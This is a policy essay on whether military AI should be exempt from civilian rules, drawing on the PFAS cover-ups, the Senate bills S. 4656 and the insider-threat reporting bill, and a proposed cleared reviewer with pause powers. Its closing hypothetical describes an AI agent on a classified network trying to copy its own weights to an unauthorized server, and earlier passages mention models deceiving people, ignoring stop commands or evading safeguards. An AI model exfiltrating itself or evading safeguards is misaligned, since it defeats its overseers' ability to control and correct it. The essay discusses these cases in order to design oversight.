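His first objection is that a lead in AI does not last. The performance gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He also disputes that China has no rules to slow it down, since Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. Finally, he argues that weak rules give adversaries new weapons, because models and methods spread quickly. A country that drops its safeguards would therefore take on a permanent risk for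 a brief advantage.

But a brief advantage may be enough for the military. The campaign in Iran lasted 38 days, so a lead of a few months could cover an entire war. Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of military strength, which depends on how well an army uses its models. Some analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expect an early lead in AI to compound. Abiri himself accepts that badly designed rules can cause harmful delay.

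Most of the dangers he describes, such as disinformation and help with biological weapons, would come from deregulating civilian AI rather than from a narrow military exemption. His argument applies mainly if the exemption covers models that civilians also use. For example, if a company could skip protecting its model weights because the Pentagon was a customer, foreign spies could steal them more easily.

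An exemption might not spare the military the cost of civilian rules. The Atlantic Council paper points out that these rules shape the market and so affect which tools companies offer the armed forces and at what price.

### Private companies hid hazards too

The military's record looks less damning when compared with that of DuPont and 3M, the main US makers of PFAS. Both companies kept quiet about the chemicals' dangers for decades, though neither had the military's exemptions. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examined 39 internal documents, most of which the public would never have seen without a lawsuit. It found that the industry knew by 1970 that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled", some 40 years before public-health researchers did.

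A list of events in *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* shows how much the companies learned:

| Year | Company | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3M | PFOA harmed monkeys' immune systems |
| 1981 | DuPont | Two of eight babies born to exposed workers had eye or tear-duct malformations |
| 1984 | DuPont | PFOA was in local drinking water |
| 1993 | 3M | PFOS appeared to pass into goats' milk, and probably would into women's |

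DuPont moved women away from PFOA in 1981 and let them return the next year, after a less worrying study of rats.

Federal law required companies to tell the EPA immediately about substantial risks like these. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of failing to do so between June 1981 and March 2001. The agency could seek at least $25,000 for each day of delay, so a single failure lasting that whole period could in theory have cost DuPont more than $180 million. According to the EPA (2005), DuPont settled in December 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty, the agency's largest of the kind, and $6.25 million of environmental projects. The total was less than 2 percent of one year's revenue from PFOA. ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA* reported that DuPont did not admit liability. In 2006, 3M paid about $1.5 million over 244 counts under the same law, some of them for late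 reports of substantial risks. It had disclosed the violations itself and admitted nothing, according to EPA's *3M Company Settlement*.

These companies stayed silent even though the EPA had full jurisdiction over them, and DuPont did so for longer than the Navy did at Camp Lejeune. Removing the military's exemptions would therefore not guarantee disclosure. But outsiders could do more about the companies once they had the evidence. A lawsuit filed in 1998 uncovered internal documents, and more than 3,500 people later received a total of $670.7 million for injury claims. The EPA also used information from the settlement to issue drinking-water orders for the area around DuPont's plant in West Virginia. One order, as amended in 2017, required clean water for anyone whose supply exceeded 70 parts per trillion of PFOA. At Tyndall, the EPA had evidence and an order but could not take the Air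 Force to court.

The military also bought PFAS foam from this industry and sprayed it for decades while manufacturers withheld much of what they knew. If a law freed AI developers from reporting flaws whenever they sold to the Pentagon, the Pentagon could know just as little about the flaws in the AI it buys.

### Missing evidence

The military failures in the public record are not a fair sample. Reporters and auditors rarely write about a base that found a leak, told its neighbors and fixed it, so the record may make the military look worse than it is. But the record also omits failures that nobody outside the military discovered. Rules can be missing from it too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defense partly because armed forces often do not publish their rules, and without publication readers cannot tell whether a rule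 exists.

There is no identical military without exemptions to compare with the US military. As the nearest substitute, Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities under the same pollution laws. Their study covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, according to a press release quoted by the Cato Institute. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely to break clean-air rules than similar private ones, and those that did were 20 percent less likely to be fined. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations.

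Those facilities are not army bases, and a city hospital has no mission that justifies secrecy. Still, the study suggests that part of the military's poor compliance comes from being a government body rather than from its legal exemptions. Fines hurt a public agency less than a company, because taxpayers cover them and the agency has no shareholders. Regulators also can't credibly threaten to close a public agency, and Teodoro and Konisky note that the EPA "could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business". If they are right, giving civilian regulators power over military AI would help less than giving them the same power over a private company's AI.

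### Why AI could be worse than pollution

A flaw in a widely used AI model exists wherever the model runs, whereas a contaminated well at one base does not contaminate every other well. The White House has told agencies to adopt commercial models and close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national-security staff. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will have the same weaknesses as any other AI. So a flaw that the military discovered and kept secret would probably remain in the version a hospital uses.

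Something similar has happened with ordinary software. The National Security Agency built a hacking tool around a Windows flaw that it had reportedly kept secret for years. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. Many victims had not installed the fix. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time to do so, but the agency would have lost an intelligence tool.

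AI can also do harm faster than chemicals. The solvents at Camp Lejeune reached people over decades, while a flaw in targeting software could contribute to many mistaken strikes in a day. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can check them. But a developer can withdraw a bad update overnight, which is impossible with polluted groundwater. Fast reporting therefore matters more for AI than it did for chemicals, because a quick warning can prevent most of the harm.

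Finally, outsiders would find it harder to discover a military AI failure than pollution. Residents of Red Hill could smell the fuel, and scientists can find PFAS in blood and soil years after a spill. A model on a classified network may leave only logs, which the military controls and can delete. Researchers can test the civilian version for the same flaws, but they would not learn what harm the military version had done. An investigator could learn more from good logs than from any soil sample, but only if someone keeps the logs and lets the investigator read them.

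### What survives for each kind of exemption

The arguments support an exemption from the rule for some combat and intelligence work, where civilian law treats the purpose of the work as the danger. The clearest case is a model for writing cyber weapons. None of the arguments justifies exempting a developer from protecting its model weights or from testing a model that civilians also use. Doubts about the pollution record hardly affect this conclusion, because it depends little on that record.

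An exemption from outside enforcement is harder to judge. Civilian officials should not be able to switch off a system during a battle, and Naval Reactors shows that the military can regulate itself strictly. However, most military programs lack Naval Reactors' safeguards, and the standoff at Tyndall shows what can happen when nobody can enforce an order. Stronger civilian powers alone might still achieve little, since DuPont's penalty was tiny and Teodoro and Konisky found regulators lenient toward public bodies.

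The case for a disclosure exemption is strong if it only lets the department withhold from the public technical details that would help an enemy, but weak if it lets the department hide incidents from every outside official. Concealment by PFAS companies strengthens the second conclusion, because it shows that secrecy did great harm in private industry too.

An exemption from liability is reasonable for decisions in combat, where trials could expose secrets and judges would have to second-guess commanders. It is much less reasonable for a company that carelessly sells the military a faulty commercial model. Lawsuits against DuPont uncovered evidence that the EPA had lacked for 20 years. A company that nobody can sue also has less reason to look for problems.

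## What would a narrower exemption look like?

Two Senate bills would put stricter rules on military AI without giving a civilian regulator any power over it. One covers how the Defense Department approves and uses AI, and the other covers what its largest AI suppliers must tell it. Both would give the department much more information about failures than it gets now, but nobody outside the department could stop a dangerous system unless Congress passed another law. A narrower exemption could include much of what is in these bills, but it would also have to give someone outside the department that power and add several other provisions the bills lack.

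### The two Senate bills

In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Its strictest rules apply to "high-consequence" uses of AI. These must include nuclear weapons, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations that affect outside networks, and analysis of particular people in the United States. The Defense Secretary can add others. The strictest rules would clearly cover Maven's targeting work but probably not most of the paperwork done on GenAI.mil.

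Before a high-consequence system goes into operation, an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior must approve it in writing. The department must first test it in realistic conditions, review whether it is legal, record its known failures, and set up logs and continuous monitoring. The monitoring requirement would address a gap GAO found in some current projects. But each requirement applies only "as appropriate to the application", and the approving official judges what is appropriate.

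The Secretary would notify the House and Senate armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of each category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, he could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment. Because only the first deployment in each category requires notice, Congress might hear about the first targeting model but not later ones.

Contractors would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, poisoned training data, foreign spying and similar breaches. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behavior, such as a model deceiving people or acting without authorization. The committees would be notified within seven days after the department receives such a report or discovers an incident itself. Only contractors whose models the Secretary has designated as frontier models would have to report, so he could narrow the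 requirement by leaving a model off the list.

Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the other bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, in October. It covers companies with military AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent reported. They would have to describe their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. The deadlines for reporting incidents are the same as in S. 4656, and the department would have 180 days to write the regulations.

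In 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, so the bill would probably cover its main AI suppliers. It would not cover a start-up with a $60 million contract, even if a weapon depended on the start-up's model. The deadlines should be manageable, because defense contractors already have to report cyber incidents that affect certain sensitive military information within 72 hours. Banks describes the bill mainly as protection against spies, and Gillibrand describes it as a guardrail against catastrophe. Addressing both concerns may give it a better chance of passing than S. 4656.

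### What could pass this year

Neither bill appears to have advanced on its own. Such measures are more likely to pass as part of the yearly defense act, which LawAI, a legal think tank, calls "one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy". The fiscal 2026 act already contains some weaker ones. Section 1533 creates a team from across the department to assess its AI models, according to ARI. Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and efficacy of its AI, according to Lawfare.

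For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee drew mainly on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons rather than on Gillibrand's. The committee's text would put the department's review of autonomous weapons into law and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Today. It would also create what the committee calls a "centralized incident reporting repository" for near misses as well as failures. The operational test office would have to check that these systems work against enemies who adapt, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The text omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets and is less specific about domestic surveillance. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon and would mostly require it to update its own directive.

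A Michigan senator argued in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that limits on AI would not have been in the defense policy bill's base text if they were controversial. Their passage has depended instead on the dispute over the war in Iran. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill because of the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The next week, the House passed its own version 216 to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

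*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune began a procedure on December 3 that could combine the defense bill with a stopgap spending measure. The combined text was not yet public, so it is unclear which AI clauses will survive. The Banks-Gillibrand reporting rules may be among them. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described similar rules as legislation he had worked on in the defense bill.

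### Exempting uses instead of agencies

Current US AI laws exclude lawful activity by the whole federal government, including civilian agencies such as the Agriculture Department. A narrower exemption would list the uses that civilian rules don't fit, mainly weapons, targeting, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence. The list in S. 4656 is a good start, though analysis of people in the United States should stay under civilian rules. Payroll, medical care and ordinary logistics should too. Developers would still have to protect their weights, test their models and report incidents, whatever the customer used the model for.

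OSHA has had a similar exemption for "uniquely military" work for more than 40 years. The Navy has needed few exceptions from OSHA's standards, so the list of exceptions for AI could probably be short too.

The main difficulty is that one system often does both exempt and non-exempt work, as Maven will with targeting and budgeting. The exemption would therefore have to apply to individual tasks. Civilian rules would cover the underlying model and the budgeting, and military rules would cover the targeting. Lawyers would have to decide some close cases, and would probably tend to exempt too much. The sorting is manageable, since a team that classified ten uses a week would get through the department's 378 in about nine months.

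A list of uses would also close a gap in S. 4656, which covers only the Defense Department and would not apply if the CIA used the same targeting software.

### An expiry date

A narrower exemption could borrow the one-year limit in RCRA, the hazardous waste law. Under S. 4656, Congress would have to approve by name each autonomous weapon that falls outside the bill's list of permitted types, and the approval would lapse after three years. One year suits AI better because the department plans to adopt new models so quickly that after three years a system might have little in common with the one officials approved.

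Military AI policy also has a precedent. When the department waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must tell Congress why and how long the waiver will last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

Renewal can become a formality, as it may have at Area 51. If each request to renew an AI exemption had to state how often the department had used it and what had gone wrong, officials would find it harder to renew it without thinking. The military could reasonably worry that a missed deadline would end an exemption in the middle of a war, but an automatic extension of perhaps 90 days during hostilities would prevent that. If the department renewed exemptions by category, it would have only a handful of requests to write each year.

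### Deferral instead of a waiver

Like the FRONTIER Act's rule for confidential releases, a narrower exemption would let developers postpone publication instead of canceling it, but it would also set a deadline. For example, a developer could immediately give an official reviewer its risk report on a custom cyber model, then publish a redacted version two years later.

Security researchers already defer disclosure, commonly giving a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. AI flaws can take longer to fix, so a fixed deadline would sometimes expose a weakness that an enemy could still exploit. In such cases, the reviewer could extend the deferral in writing for a limited time.

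A narrower exemption would create a growing store of secret reports that spies would want to read. The Defense Department could reduce the risk of espionage by keeping the full reports on its own classified network and letting the reviewer read them there.

### A reviewer with clearance

The reviewer would need a security clearance and technical staff, and would have to report to someone outside the chain of command. The closest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has recently been crippled by vacancies. To avoid that problem, an AI reviewer should have a single head, with a deputy who takes over automatically if the post falls vacant. The law should also let the reviewer, not the department, decide what information the review requires.

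Deciding where to put the office is harder. GAO is independent of the president and already reads classified files. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove him. GAO could therefore inspect military AI but not order anyone to switch it off. An office in the executive branch could have that power, but a president might fire its head. An eight-year term, like that of the Naval Reactors director, and a duty to explain any dismissal to Congress would help protect that person.

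A bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a system for testing frontier models before their public release. Congress could extend such a board's work to military models, but it would have to tie testing to something other than public release, because a model built only for the armed forces may never be released publicly.

The objection that outsiders cannot judge a targeting system would be strongest at first, before the office had hired or borrowed enough officers. The office would also need AI experts, who are scarce and expensive. If it were the size of the nuclear safety board, which has about 110 staff, it could probably examine the high-consequence systems closely but only a sample of the rest.

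### The power to stop a system

The nuclear safety board can only advise. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine program, and Britain's Defence Safety Authority are better precedents because both can block unsafe work. Under S. 4656, the people responsible for a high-consequence system must have the "practical ability" to pause it. That is useful in an emergency, but those people answer to the commander who wants the system running.

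A civilian reviewer with similar power could refuse to certify a high-consequence model before deployment and could order a pause if something went wrong later. Because a pause could disable a missile defense system during an attack, the Defense Secretary should be able to override it immediately, for perhaps 30 days. The override should be in writing, with a copy to the armed services committees, so that there is a record of who accepted the risk.

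Congress would need to provide a way to enforce the pause, because the Justice Department does not sue other federal agencies. It could bar the Defense Department from spending money on a model during a pause. It could also make the order binding on the developer, since a court can enforce an order against a company without the government suing itself.

Some pauses would be mistakes. If the reviewer paused a chatbot on GenAI.mil for a week over a false alarm, hundreds of thousands of people would have to write memos without it. A mistaken pause in a targeting system could lead to deaths, so the override has to be quick.

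### Public totals

The department could publish the number of AI incidents by severity and broad type without naming the units or systems, much as Naval Reactors publishes radiation doses but not reactor designs. The Senate's proposed repository would collect most of the necessary data, though the committee does not mention publishing any of it in its summary.

An enemy would learn very little from one yearly figure for the whole department, published some months late. A greater danger is that people would misread it. If a unit starts reporting its near misses properly, its total rises even though it has become safer, and a commander who fears bad headlines may prefer not to count them. The reviewer should audit the numbers, and the department should publish near misses separately from actual harm. This would cost little once the repository existed.

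### Telling civilians about shared flaws

The government already has a process for deciding whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it for spying. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies, including the Commerce Department, weigh the benefit to intelligence against the danger to everyone who uses the software. It is unclear whether that process covers an AI model's tendency to misbehave, which is not an ordinary bug.

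A narrower exemption would require the department to tell the developer promptly about any flaw that probably also exists in the civilian version. The department could usually do this without revealing the mission. An engineer needs to know that a model ignores a stop command after several hours of work, but not that it was searching for submarines.

The CATS Act, a bill that Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced in July, could help with the next step. In a release from Senator Banks's office (2026), supporters say it would let AI companies share information about cyber threats and loss of control without breaching antitrust law. One company could then warn competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

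Disclosing flaws in American models would sometimes deprive intelligence agencies of a useful way to attack Chinese models, which may have the same flaws. The agencies could ask the reviewer to delay disclosure, but not indefinitely. The department would also have to decide by a set deadline whether to let the developer fix the military copy, which the White House's June memorandum does not require.

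### Compensation

If injured people cannot have a trial because the evidence is secret, the government could pay them without one. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 pays fixed sums to people who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada and later developed certain cancers. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was negligent, or even that fallout caused their own illness.

A similar fund for military AI could cover civilians in the United States and troops, whom *Feres* prevents from suing the government. An examiner with a security clearance would read the logs and decide whether an AI failure had probably contributed to the injury. Covering foreign civilians in war zones would be harder. The military already makes voluntary payments to some of them, but Congress may be unwilling to go further.

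Such a fund could also protect careless companies by having taxpayers pay for their mistakes, so the government should be able to recover the money from a developer that hid a flaw or skipped an obvious test. The cost is hard to predict because nobody knows how many people military AI will injure, but waiting is also expensive, as the Camp Lejeune claims show.

### A model tries to copy itself

Suppose an AI agent is searching intelligence files on a classified network. It runs on a commercial model that millions of civilians also use. One night the agent tries to copy the model's weights to a server it has no permission to use. A security filter blocks the transfer, and a military technician sees the alert the next morning. The developer has no staff on the network.

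| Rules in force | Who must hear, and by when | Who can stop the military model | What happens to the civilian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nobody outside the department | The military | Nothing, unless the department chooses to tell the developer |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Commerce, within 72 hours of the developer reasonably believing that a reportable incident has occurred | The military | The developer or Commerce can act, but only if they find out |
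| S. 4656 | The armed services committees, within seven days of the department's discovery | The military, or Congress by passing a law | Nothing, unless the department chooses to tell the developer |
| Combined design | The reviewer within 24 hours, the developer and Commerce within 72 hours, the committees within seven days | The military or the reviewer, subject to the Secretary's override | The developer looks for the same flaw and fixes it |

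Under a full exemption, the technician would probably tell a security officer, and the military might handle the problem well by shutting down the agent, searching for copies and warning other units. It could also decide that the filter had worked and close the ticket. Nobody outside the military would know which it had done, and the same model would keep running in hospitals and banks.

The FRONTIER Act puts the duty to report on the company, so it would help only if someone in the military told the developer about the attempt and the developer concluded that a failed attempt was reportable. That conclusion is doubtful because nobody obtained the weights and the operators arguably kept control of the model. If the company did report it and the danger was serious enough, Commerce could suspend the civilian version, but probably not the military one.

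S. 4656 has a much better definition. It covers a model that "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" its own weights, so a blocked attempt counts. The department would also have to notify Congress of incidents it discovers itself, even if the developer never finds out.

But the bill does not define when the department has discovered something. The seven days could start when the technician sees the alert, or when headquarters accepts that the transfer was not a misconfigured backup, after long internal checking like the Navy's at Hunters Point. The bill sets no penalty for a late notice, and nobody outside the department could see the alert and notice the delay.

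The department would also be reporting on itself at nearly every other stage. If the developer did learn of the attempt, it would report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the office responsible for spreading AI through the military. The Secretary could also choose the Under Secretary to approve high-consequence systems, and the Under Secretary would then receive the evidence that the approval had been a mistake. The bill lists seven recipients, including the department's information chief, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI security center. All the named ones belong to the department, and the Secretary decides whether any other agency gets a copy.

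The two committees are the exception, and they are a real improvement on a full exemption. They could hold a closed hearing, demand the logs or threaten the program's funding. But they would start with the department's own summary, and passing a law to stop one agent would take months. Enacting the FRONTIER Act as well would not fill the gap, because neither bill requires the military to tell the developer.

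Under the combined design, the alert would reach the reviewer by Wednesday morning, before anyone had decided what it meant. The reviewer's staff would read the agent's instructions and logs. They might find that an officer had told the agent to back up everything it used, and that it had taken the order literally. The reviewer could then close the case within a day or two, and it would appear in the next yearly report as a near miss.

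If the logs showed no such instruction, the reviewer could pause the agent on every classified network where it ran. If the commander needed the agent for an operation under way, the Secretary could override the pause and tell the committees why. By Friday the developer would have a description of what the model did, with the intelligence work removed, and could try to reproduce the behavior on the civilian version. The attempt might fail, since models often behave differently with different tools and instructions. The developer would then need someone with a clearance to run its tests on the military copy, which is slow, but it would at least know there was something to look for.
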